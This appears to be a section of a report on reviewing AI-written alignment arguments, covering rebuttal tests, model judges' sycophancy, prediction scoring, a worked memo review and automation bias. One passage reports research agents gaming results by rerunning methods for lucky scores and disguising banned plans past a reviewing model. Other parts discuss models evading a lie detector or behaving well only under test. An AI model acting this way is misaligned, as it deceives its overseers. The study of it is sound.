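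### Whether false beliefs are easier to undo

If only true beliefs lasted, a judge could test a belief by waiting a few weeks to see whether it persisted. The two conspiracy studies seem to support this idea. In the 2024 study, corrections lasted at least two months, whereas in the 2026 study, conspiracy beliefs that a model had strengthened collapsed within minutes when a second conversation corrected them.

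In the first 2026 experiment, the corrective conversation lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where participants had started. The retained share was therefore about −5.8 / 13.6, or −43%. With ordinary GPT-4o, the retained share was about −27%. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also gave the corrective conversation to participants whose belief the model had lowered, and that reduction survived.

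However, the comparison is much less fair than it looks. Before the correction, participants who had heard the case for a theory read that the AI might have used fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood this. The correcting model had access to the whole earlier conversation and the persuader's instructions, and its task was to find false claims, which would naturally weaken a case for a false theory more than a case against one. The other group, which had heard the case against a theory, received no equally determined argument for it, and the first conversations suggest that such an argument could have restored much of their lost belief.

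The two studies also differ in that the 2024 follow-up tested whether a belief lasts when nobody challenges it, while the 2026 correction tested whether it survives an immediate challenge. Nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted if left alone, because it would have been unethical to send people home with them. The studies therefore don't show that true beliefs last longer than false ones, but they do show that a well-informed rebuttal, delivered soon afterwards, can undo a false change of mind. This is a good reason to give judges the rebuttal in the same sitting. The coordinator shouldn't copy the warning about fabricated information, since that would probably lower belief in sound arguments as well.

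Some evidence suggests that persuasion weakens when few facts are available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested conversations about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk, within days of each attack. Little was known yet, especially about the first attacker. Belief fell by about 7 points in both cases, roughly half the effect of the 2024 study. One to two months later, the researchers asked about conspiracies around new events. Participants from the first experiment were less inclined to believe in one, but those from the second showed no significant difference. Since these were different beliefs from the ones discussed, the results provide little evidence about how long the original change lasted.

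A critic of the detector memo would also have few established facts to draw on.

### When the judge is a model

A model can go through the same stages in a few minutes, but its changes of mind are more suspect because models often give up a correct answer when a user objects. This is a form of the sycophancy described earlier.

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight current models 200 questions and then had a user push a particular answer for three turns. Where a question had a known answer, the user pushed a wrong one. In the simplest version, the user gave no reasons and insisted a little more firmly each time. The models adopted the user's answer in 15.0% of these conversations, and slightly less often when the user added a fallacy or an emotional appeal.

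How often a model gave in depended mostly on how hard the user's claim was to check. The models gave in on well-established facts 1.3% of the time. On logic puzzles, they gave in 6.4% of the time when one clue could refute the user's answer and 29.7% when refuting it took 4 to 16 clues. Among these harder puzzles, they gave in on 35.5% of those they couldn't solve but only 3.5% of those they could. Maximum reasoning lowered two models' concession rates on the hard puzzles from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

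More reasoning helped because a model can check the answer to a puzzle by reasoning. On a conceptual question, the model may be more like one that can't solve the puzzle and can judge only by the other party's confidence. It is still worth having a model judge reason more, but we can't assume this will work as well on conceptual questions.

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, removed the insistent user. They had models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then showed these arguments to models that had just answered correctly. Even the steadiest of the seven models dropped its correct answer 17.5% of the time, and the least steady did so 97.3% of the time. When the researchers swapped arguments between models, the choice of judge explained 77% of the variation in these rates and the choice of writer only 12%. Choosing the most effective argument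 for each question raised the rate by up to 23.6 points, so a critic that drafts many rebuttals and submits the best one will get more concessions without being right more often. (All seven models ran with reasoning switched off.)

A model's concession is therefore poor evidence that a rebuttal was good. Measuring the strength of that evidence also requires knowing how often the model concedes when the rebuttal is correct. Suppose it concedes to 80% of correct rebuttals and 50% of incorrect ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, so a concession would raise a judge's confidence that the rebuttal is correct from 50% to 62%. The ratio may be below 1 for objections without content. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), empty challenges make models abandon right answers but don't get them to correct wrong ones. A refusal to concede needs the same check, because a stubborn model will also reject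 good rebuttals.

Pressure over many turns is another risk. *SPINE* (2026) tracked how often models gave up a correct position during a conversation, and found that they resisted better when the user pushed something unethical than when the user pushed a false assumption. The suggested reason is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests but not to defend a correct fact against someone who keeps disputing it. A single rebuttal and a single reply are therefore safer than a long argument with the judge.

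How the coordinator presents the texts also matters. Kim and Khashabi (2025) found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models often defer to a rebuttal sent as the user's next message, even when they can identify the right answer when shown both sides together. The coordinator should therefore start a new session for each measurement and put the memo and the rebuttal in one prompt as two unattributed texts, swapping their order in half the sessions. The prompt shouldn't say that the judge wrote either text. In Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiments, telling a model that the wrong argument was its own earlier work made it give in more often, by 7 points on average.

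### How the test goes wrong

A well-presented rebuttal can turn judges against a sound argument. In the COVID-19 debates described earlier, about one in eight judges who began with the right answer had given it up by the end, even though both sides spoke. The coordinator can estimate how much of a drop is due to presentation by giving some judges a sham rebuttal, as long and fluent as the real one, that attacks a claim the memo doesn't make. If belief falls from 60% to 50% after the sham and from 60% to 40% after the real rebuttal, only half of the real rebuttal's effect comes from its content. A judge who can't say which claim the rebuttal damaged, and whose belief doesn't recover when the author answers it, has probably been put off by the tone of the dispute.

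An unsound argument can also survive rebuttal, for example when the critic misses the flaw. A rebuttal of the detector memo that only criticized the 4% of lies the detector misses would leave most of the change of mind in place, and the high retained share would look like a success. A vague argument may survive any rebuttal because it makes no definite claim to refute. Developers who keep the arguments with the highest retained shares will collect some vague ones, so a judge should fill in the rubric's clarity score before treating a high share as a good sign.

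A good rebuttal may also fail because the judge is too attached to the new view to accept it. Attachment does make older beliefs harder to change. In the 2024 conspiracy paper, the conversations lowered belief by only about 6 points among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, compared with averages of 12 and 17 points in its two studies. The 2026 participants gave up their new beliefs easily, but they had held them for only a few minutes and had no stake in them. A specialist who has spent a week defending the memo to colleagues may behave more like the people whose conspiracy theory was extremely important to them.

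Judges may keep the same probability after a rebuttal because the rebuttal is weak or because they are attached to the number they recorded. To find out which, the coordinator can add a group that reads the memo and the rebuttal together and gives a probability only at the end. Suppose the original judges stay at 55% after the rebuttal. If the new group also finishes near 55%, attachment isn't the explanation, and the coordinator should try another critic before concluding that the memo is sound. If the new group finishes at 40%, the original judges are probably attached to their earlier number, and the coordinator should use the new group's verdict.

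## Demanding predictions and checking them

All the safeguards so far end with somebody reading a text and forming an opinion. A reviewer can also ask what the argument implies about an experiment nobody has run yet, and then have somebody run it, since good writing can't change the result.

### What makes a prediction useful

The author has to state a prediction before anyone knows the result. The figures in the detector memo don't count as predictions, because the drop in lies from 11% to 1% was already known and the model could choose an explanation to fit it.

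A prediction must also be able to turn out false, so it needs a measure, a threshold and a date. "The penalty will work on larger models" could fit almost any result. A much riskier prediction is that a model ten times larger, trained with the same penalty by the end of March, will lie on fewer than 3% of the questions in a test that doesn't use the detector.

Finally, people who accept the claim and people who reject it have to give the result different probabilities. The reviewer's third crux was whether results on today's models hold for far more capable ones, and they gave it 50%. Suppose they think the larger model has an 80% chance of passing the test if the crux is true. If it is false, they still give a pass 40%, since the penalty could work at ten times the size and fail later. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of

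0.80 / 0.40 = 2,

and a failure has a ratio of

0.20 / 0.60 = 1/3.

A pass would raise the probability of the crux from 50% to 67%, and a failure would lower it to 25%. A failure would be stronger evidence because a pass is the more likely result. The memo's conclusion depends only partly on this crux, so its probability would move from 20% to about 23% after a pass or about 15% after a failure.

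By contrast, the prediction that the detector will fire less often after training doesn't distinguish an honest model from one that has learned to evade the detector, since both would set it off less often. If this result has a 99% probability under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a successful prediction is no evidence for the memo's claim. Such predictions nearly always come true, so they appeal to an author who wants a good record.

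A coordinator can collect useful predictions like this:

1. Ask the author for five to ten results it expects within a few months, each with a probability.
2. Ask the critic how likely each result would be if the argument were wrong. The author shouldn't supply this number, because a low one makes any success look impressive. If the result has an 80% chance when the claim is true, the ratio is 8 on an author's estimate of 10% and only 1.14 on a critic's estimate of 70%.
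3. Choose the results on which the two sides differ most, and store the predictions where nobody can edit them.
4. Have someone other than the author run the experiments, and report all the outcomes, including the misses.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two alignment researchers who disagree about how AI will develop, publicly recorded different predictions about the same event. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post from early 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16%. Christiano wrote that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit (a likelihood ratio of 2) and might raise his own probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. An AI did reach that standard in 2025. Because Christiano had already said how he would update, he couldn't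 easily dismiss the result afterwards.

### Keeping score over many predictions

One result says little about a forecaster, so a developer that receives many arguments from the same model should score its predictions together. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²,

where N is the number of predictions, p is each stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question alone, Christiano would score (0.08 − 1)² = 0.85, and Yudkowsky, at 16%, would score 0.71. Both did worse than a coin toss on that one event.

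Suppose the author and the critic of the detector memo make four predictions (the numbers are invented):

| Result | Author | Critic | Happened? | Author's penalty | Critic's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on long honest answers stay below 5% | 90% | 70% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| The detector catches kinds of lies missing from its training set | 80% | 40% | No | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Lying stays low after further training on coding | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
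| Small models stop lying, confirmed without the detector | 70% | 30% | No | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The author thought all four results were likely and received large penalties for the two that didn't happen. Exaggerating doesn't help under this rule. Someone who believes a result is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for saying 90%.

Four predictions are too few to tell skill from luck. The average difference of 0.17 has a standard error of about 0.16. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take around 40 predictions with a similar spread, and more if many rest on the same assumption and so tend to fail together. The comparison is also fair only if both sides forecast the same results, since anyone can get an excellent score on questions with obvious answers.

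### When researchers carried out the AI's ideas

In the 2024 study described earlier, reviewers scored AI and human research ideas with names hidden and style evened out, but the study didn't establish whether the scores predicted how well the ideas would work in practice. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, a preregistered study, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this by having people carry out some of the ideas.

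Sixty-six researchers signed up and 43 finished. Nearly all the others left for personal reasons. Each researcher chose topics they knew, and the organizers assigned them a random idea on one of those topics without saying whether a person or an AI had written it. Nineteen of the completed projects used human ideas, and 24 used ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants could change details such as datasets but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each project produced code and a four-page paper. Fifty-eight expert reviewers then wrote 181 reviews, also without knowing where the ideas came from. All the scores below are out of 10.

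| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas started with a significant lead on all four measures but fell significantly further than the human ideas and finished behind on all four. The final differences were not significant when each idea counted once. Some were significant when each review counted separately, but several reviews of one project aren't independent. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't establish that they were worse than the human ideas.

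Luck may explain part of the fall in scores. The AI ideas in this group had averaged 5.38 overall before anyone carried them out, compared with the 4.85 reported for AI ideas in the 2024 study. If their first reviewers happened to be generous, new reviewers would have scored them lower anyway. That could account for about half a point of the two-point fall.

The changes participants made don't explain much either. They averaged 2.9 per human idea and 3.1 per AI idea. In six AI projects, participants replaced a proposed human-rater study with an automatic evaluation, but excluding those projects didn't change the result. More likely, the first reviewers had assumed the methods would work. One wrote that an AI idea would deserve publication at any conference if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much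 to run, or had no proper comparison. One AI idea called for data that turned out not to exist.

The study is direct evidence that reviewers can overrate AI-written proposals even when authorship is hidden and style is normalized. The first reviewers rated the AI ideas 1.2 points higher for expected effectiveness, but that lead disappeared when the ratings were based on experimental results. Given the controls for authorship and style, something in the content most likely made the AI ideas look more promising than they were.

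The early scores also predicted poorly which ideas would do well. The correlation between the overall scores before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. With only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for them could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3, but even 0.3 would make the first review a weak filter.

All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the model that wrote them dates from 2024. Current models may write better ideas or be better at making weak ones look good. The reviewers were also judging proposals, which usually give only brief reasons for expecting success. An alignment argument gives its reasons at length, so a judge has more to check and perhaps also more to be misled by.

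A smaller study suggests the same thing. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) compared ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge who saw only the text preferred the untested version in 10 of 26 pairs, and access to the literature didn't prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but there was no experimental evidence that they were.

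### How well people and models predict experiments

If reviewers could predict results accurately, they wouldn't need to spend 100 hours on each idea. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked specialists which of two methods from published papers had performed better on several benchmarks. On 45 pairs, the majority vote of five specialists was right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Even the best specialist on each topic, picked with hindsight, averaged 60.0%. The specialists spent about nine minutes on each pair and were often misled when the more mathematically complex method did worse.

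A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons, with a tool for finding related papers, got 64.4% of those pairs right. It beat the specialists' vote by only seven pairs, so its lead is uncertain. On the full set of 1,585 pairs it reached 77%, while models without that training did about as well as chance. The trained model also got 63.6% right on unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, whose results it couldn't have seen.

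*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports an even larger gain from training, with a small model's accuracy rising from 20.1% to 77.1%. But guessing would give 50%, so the 20.1% probably reflects how the model answered or how the test scored it more than bad judgment about research.

By October 2026, frontier models could predict the results of machine learning experiments fairly well without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose changes to working programs on eight machine learning tasks, asking for improvements half the time and for plausible changes that would worsen the score the other half. Five models then saw each idea and its code and predicted the new score. On the 269 usable ideas, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5,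 predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, with an R² of 0.49, meaning its predictions and the outcomes shared about half their variance. The weakest model got the direction right 69% of the time, with an R² of 0.13.

All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on one task and 0.39 on another. The models weren't noticeably more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas.

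*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets a harder comparison. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments and could see earlier results from the same project. Always repeating the last score does reasonably well, with an average error of 0.61 on the paper's scale. Because runs vary randomly, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and if the trend continues they will have closed 90% of it by late 2030. However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are quick and easy to score, unlike most alignment questions.

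There is less evidence on predicting alignment failures. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) asks models to look at training data and predict, before any training, whether the resulting model will misbehave. Frontier models are not naturally good at this, but a forecaster that breaks the question into parts does significantly better than chance.

None of these forecasts is accurate enough to replace an experiment, but they can help a coordinator choose which experiments to run. Before testing a prediction from the detector memo, the coordinator could describe the experiment to several models that haven't read the memo and ask how likely the predicted result is. If they already give it a 90% chance, a success will probably add little support for the memo, so a prediction they give a 30% chance is worth more attention.

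### AI proposals judged by results

Chen, Wen and Kirchner built a system that judges AI proposals almost entirely by results (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, August 2026). In this project from Anthropic's fellowship program, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours.

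An agent writes a short paper that describes its method and contains no results. The system freezes the text so the agent can't change its explanation later. The agent then trains a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores the model on three to five benchmarks, plus checks of general ability. The quality of the writing doesn't affect the score.

Chen and colleagues kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten kinds of misbehavior, the leading method did better on this benchmark than the untrained model. They then used the benchmark to pick one of the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of that method. For an independent test, they used Petri, a tool in which a model invents new scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behavior over several turns. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.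 They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may share some blind spots with the Claude agents, ran and judged the Petri conversations.

Predictions should cover several different measures, because methods developed on a single benchmark did not generalize. The predictions should also cover what is supposed to stay the same. The checks of general ability could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten chosen methods passed these checks, even though the models' ability to follow instructions fell with every method, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

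The best AI methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven kinds of misbehavior the researchers addressed. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The highest of that many noisy scores usually overstates how well the method works.

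Some agents tried to exploit that noise. Of the 1,601 methods, the researchers confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 of these cases, an agent retrained the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, an agent disguised a banned plan to get it past the model that reviews proposals. One prepared to defend its imitation of a test as "a generic pressure pattern". None of the disguised plans reached the top three, but one lucky rerun did. A single good result may therefore be chance, so a coordinator should ask for several runs and set a prediction's threshold above the normal variation between them. In the experiments by Jaffe and Sherburn, the strongest human researchers measured this variation at the start, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

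In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The alignment score reached 65% in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. But here Sonnet 5 was optimizing that same Petri score, so the 65% isn't a result on an unseen test.

These methods succeeded on problems that already had good benchmarks. Another version of the paper includes this restriction in its title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

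### Claims about systems that don't exist yet

The detector memo is about the developer's next system, which nobody can test before it exists or safely allow to fail afterwards. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, alignment researchers have to test a substitute, such as a weaker model or one trained to misbehave, and then judge what the result implies about the next system.

For the memo, a nearby prediction would be that small models trained with the penalty stop lying. To apply a success to the next system, the reviewer has to assume that:

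- a detector can still read deception in the larger model;
- evading the detector doesn't become easier relative to honesty as models improve;
- the larger model doesn't recognize the test and behave well only there;
- the lies in the test resemble the ones that would do serious damage.

Experimenters can check the first two assumptions at several model sizes. They could train every model except the largest, ask both sides to predict how the largest will behave, and only then train it. This is similar to predicting how the next system will behave, though an ability such as recognizing tests might appear suddenly between one size and the next. The third assumption is harder to check, because a model that recognizes tests might recognize that check too. The fourth is largely conceptual.

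Doubt about these assumptions limits how much any experiment on small models can show. Suppose a good result has an 80% chance if the claim about the next system is true and 40% if it is false, but only when the small models resemble that system in the relevant ways. If they don't, the result has a 60% chance either way. A reviewer who thinks the resemblance is 50% likely should use a ratio of

(0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.70 / 0.50 = 1.4

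instead of 2. Better experiments on the same small models help only up to a point. Even if the good result were certain when the claim is true and impossible when it is false, the ratio would be 0.80 / 0.30, or about 2.7. To go beyond that, the reviewer needs evidence for the resemblance itself.

Some results so far have carried over to new models or tasks, and others have not. The methods found by Chen and colleagues kept working on somewhat larger models. In an earlier project, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents looked for ways to train a stronger model on the advice of a weaker one. Their best method recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two small models, compared with 23% for human researchers. It recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second-best method worked on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried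 the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, it produced no statistically significant improvement. They tried only one method there, with simple scoring, so it might have worked with more effort. Still, a reviewer who had accepted the method because of the 97% result would have been too confident.

Demanding predictions can also distort which arguments a developer accepts. Claims about today's benchmarks produce successful predictions within weeks. A claim about a rare failure that appears only after days of independent work may take months to test, and a failure with no benchmark leaves an automated researcher with no score to improve. If developers reward successful predictions regardless of subject, authors will write more arguments about what is easy to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn found some sign that skill on measurable problems carries over only partly to others.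 When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models were about half as efficient as before, although with so few tasks the drops weren't statistically significant.

A reviewer can reduce this distortion by linking each prediction to a claim in the rubric. The memo's false-alarm rate is easy to test, but it scored only 0.2 for centrality, so even ten successful predictions about it would barely support the conclusion.

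An argument can be sound even if nobody can test it this year. If its author can say what would count against the claim, and the obstacle to testing it is time or safety, the reviewer should keep the probability they reached using the other safeguards and mark the claim as untested. If the author can't name any result that would count against the claim, even one from a weaker model, the claim may be too vague to assess, and the author should restate it before the review continues.

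## Combining the checks on one argument

To use all these safeguards on one argument, a developer has to decide who does what, in which order, and when to stop. The order matters because some steps lose their value once the judges have seen what comes later. For example, a judge who has already read the critic's rebuttal can no longer assess the memo on its own.

### A full review of the detector memo

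Suppose the developer plans to release its next system with fewer restrictions if the memo's conclusion holds. The whole review described here is invented, including the times. A coordinator runs the review but doesn't judge. Three specialists are the judges, a model from another developer is the critic, and an engineer who didn't work on the memo runs the experiments.

| Working day | Step | Who | What they record | Hours |
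|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Register the memo | Coordinator, author | Conclusion in one sentence, all drafts so far, rules for stopping and for the verdict | 2 |
| 1 | Write down beliefs and cruxes | Judges | Probabilities, and findings that would change them | 3 |
| 2 | Read the memo blind and score it | Judges | New probability, rubric scores, guess at the author | 9 |
| 3 | Measure the detector's hit rate again | Engineer | The result, whatever it is | 4 |
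| 3 | Obtain the critic's case and the author's reply | Coordinator, both models | The texts, and any false quotations | 3 |
| 4 | Read the exchange | Judges | A probability after each text, with a reason | 6 |
| 5 | Discuss, then estimate again in private | Judges, coordinator | Final scores and probabilities | 4 |
| 5 | Fix the predictions | Coordinator, both models | Results expected, with probabilities | 3 |
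| 6–25 | Run the experiment | Engineer | All outcomes, including misses | 40 |
| 26 | Update and write the verdict | Judges, coordinator | Verdict and unchecked premises | 4 |

This comes to 78 hours of work over about five weeks. The engineer accounts for 44 of them and each judge for eight. The judges' probabilities for the memo's conclusion change as follows:

| Judge | Before reading | After the memo | After the exchange | After discussion | After the experiment |
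|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 12% |
| Second | 30% | 60% | 45% | 30% | 15% |
| Third | 15% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 8% |

The first judge is the reviewer whose list of three cruxes justified only about 25%. The exchange about slight shifts doesn't change this judge's estimate because it concerns a crux already on the list. In the discussion, the second judge realizes they had mistaken the paragraph about novels and fraud for a report of an experiment, and goes back to 30%.

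At the end of the first week, the verdict is "undecided". The engineer has reproduced the 96% hit rate, but the objection about slight shifts still removes about 60% of the memo's force. The engineer then trains small models with the penalty and checks for lies without using the detector. The author had put the chance that the lying would stop at 70%, and the critic had put it at 30%. The models keep lying, so the first judge lowers the first crux to 10%, as their list requires, and the conclusion to about 12%. The coordinator reports the memo as rejected.

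Any of the following would have ended the review sooner:

- Nobody can state the conclusion in a sentence that could turn out to be false.
- The judges can't follow a claim on which the whole argument depends.
- The engineer's hit rate is far below 96%.
- All three judges confirm an objection that removes at least 80% of the argument's force.
- The coordinator finds drafts that the author didn't declare.

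In each case the coordinator rejects the memo or returns it to its author. No rule allows the coordinator to accept a memo early, because a review that stops as soon as the results look good will accept more unsound arguments that passed the early checks by chance.

### A short version for minor claims

At eight hours per argument, a specialist who reviews one day a week can judge about 50 arguments a year, but a model can write that many in an afternoon. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* warns that AI-written research may make evaluation, rather than production, the limit on how fast knowledge grows.

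Overloaded reviewers may also pass the work to a model. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that a detection firm flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at a 2026 machine learning conference as entirely AI-generated. The detector may have made mistakes, but even a much lower figure would matter. If all three judges asked the same model what to think of the memo without telling the coordinator, the coordinator would be counting one opinion three times.

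A full review therefore makes sense only for claims on which a major decision rests. For a claim where a mistake would be cheap and would soon come to light, such as which of two detectors to try first, one judge can do a short version in about an hour:

1. Write down a probability and the main crux (5 minutes).
2. Read the argument without the author's name and score its most important claim (25 minutes).
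3. Ask a model from another developer for the best objection, and check it (25 minutes).
4. Record the verdict and what remains unchecked (5 minutes).

The coordinator can have other judges fully review one in ten of these arguments, chosen at random, to see how often the short version gets it wrong. A claim that passed the short version also needs a full review before anyone uses it in a release decision.

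### Why judges commit themselves before seeing advice

In both versions, the judge forms an opinion of the argument before seeing a model's comments on it. This order is meant to limit automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and overlook evidence against it.

Training people to question the advice doesn't remove this bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in which 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

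Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

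Specialists may be less prone to automation bias in their everyday work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it tested specialists on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that found it in specialists doing such tasks reported much weaker effects. It is unclear whether judges of alignment arguments resemble these specialists, because they know the subject but rarely find out whether their past verdicts were right.

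Some evidence suggests that committing first helps. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation if they had to decide before seeing it. It also cites findings that explanations can make over-reliance worse, except when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A critic's case is also an explanation, which is another reason to make its objections easy to check.

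However, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders directly and found no benefit from answering first. In the trial, 70 doctors worked through difficult cases with an AI. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, a difference that wasn't significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better. But this AI scored higher alone than either group did with its help, so deferring to it was usually a good idea. The trial doesn't show which order is better when the advice is persuasive but wrong, as an AI-written alignment argument may be.

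The early verdict would be worth recording even if the order had no effect on accuracy, because comparing it with the final verdict shows whether the advice changed the judge's mind. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a simple measure of automation bias, the rate at which people give up a correct judgment after seeing wrong advice. A coordinator can calculate this rate on arguments with planted flaws, but only if the judges wrote down their verdicts before reading the advice.

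The judges' scores could also influence the critic. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyze each case before considering the doctor's answer, but judging from the transcripts, it seemed to lean towards that answer anyway. Leaving the scores out of the critic's prompt would therefore be safer than telling it to ignore them.

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to show people how far to trust each piece of advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this in a trial with 72 doctors, where half of the advice again contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw the AI's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial doesn't separate the effects of the two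 aids. The traffic light is less promising for alignment arguments, because all three models may miss the same gap and the light would then show green.

### Letting the judges talk

The judges also record their scores before they talk to each other. In the Delphi method, an established way of questioning experts, the experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The discussion on day 5 follows a shorter, related method called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate).

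In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) used IDEA to predict whether 25 published findings in the social and behavioral sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Five groups, each with five people, considered every finding. Participants had about 15 minutes to read a claim and write down a probability and their reasons. They then saw the others' anonymous answers, talked for about 15 minutes and gave a second estimate in private. The researchers combined these estimates mathematically, so the participants didn't have to agree.

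The participants predicted 84% of the outcomes correctly, and those who considered a wider range of reasons were more accurate. But every group used IDEA, so we can't tell from the 84% how much the method added. Wintle and colleagues mention an earlier project in which people answering a simple survey, with no discussion, got 86% right on 21 other experiments. They also mention five cancer studies that experts mostly expected to succeed, all of which failed. Across the much larger research program that included the IDEA study, experts were reasonably accurate, according to the Population Association of America's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026).

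The evidence on Delphi is mixed too. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review, says that groups using it predict more accurately than unstructured groups, but that it takes extra rounds and participants drop out. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports experiments in which people who revised their answers after group feedback were no more or less accurate than people who didn't. *BARD* (2020) noted that nobody had yet tested Delphi on complex reasoning problems, which include judging alignment arguments.

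Bowkis and colleagues think methods like Delphi are probably insufficient for automated alignment research, because human judgment is limited. A discussion can correct a misreading, as it did for the second judge, but it can't supply an idea that none of the judges has had. The discussion still seems worth four hours of people's time if nobody has to reach a consensus. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses IDEA this way to estimate AI risk, letting experts keep their first answers if the discussion doesn't change their minds. For the memo, the coordinator would report the median and the range, which were 25% and 15% to 30% before the experiment.

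### What a second check adds

Combining several estimates or verdicts is easy if they are independent. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out that common methods for pooling experts' judgments assume independence. This assumption makes a large difference to the result.

The review described earlier accepts 70% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Its acceptance raised the probability that an argument is sound from 30% to 60%, or odds of 1.5. Suppose a second review with the same two rates also accepts the argument. If its errors are independent of the first review's, the odds rise to 1.5 × 3.5 = 5.25, a probability of 84%. If it always repeats the first review's verdict, the probability stays at 60%.

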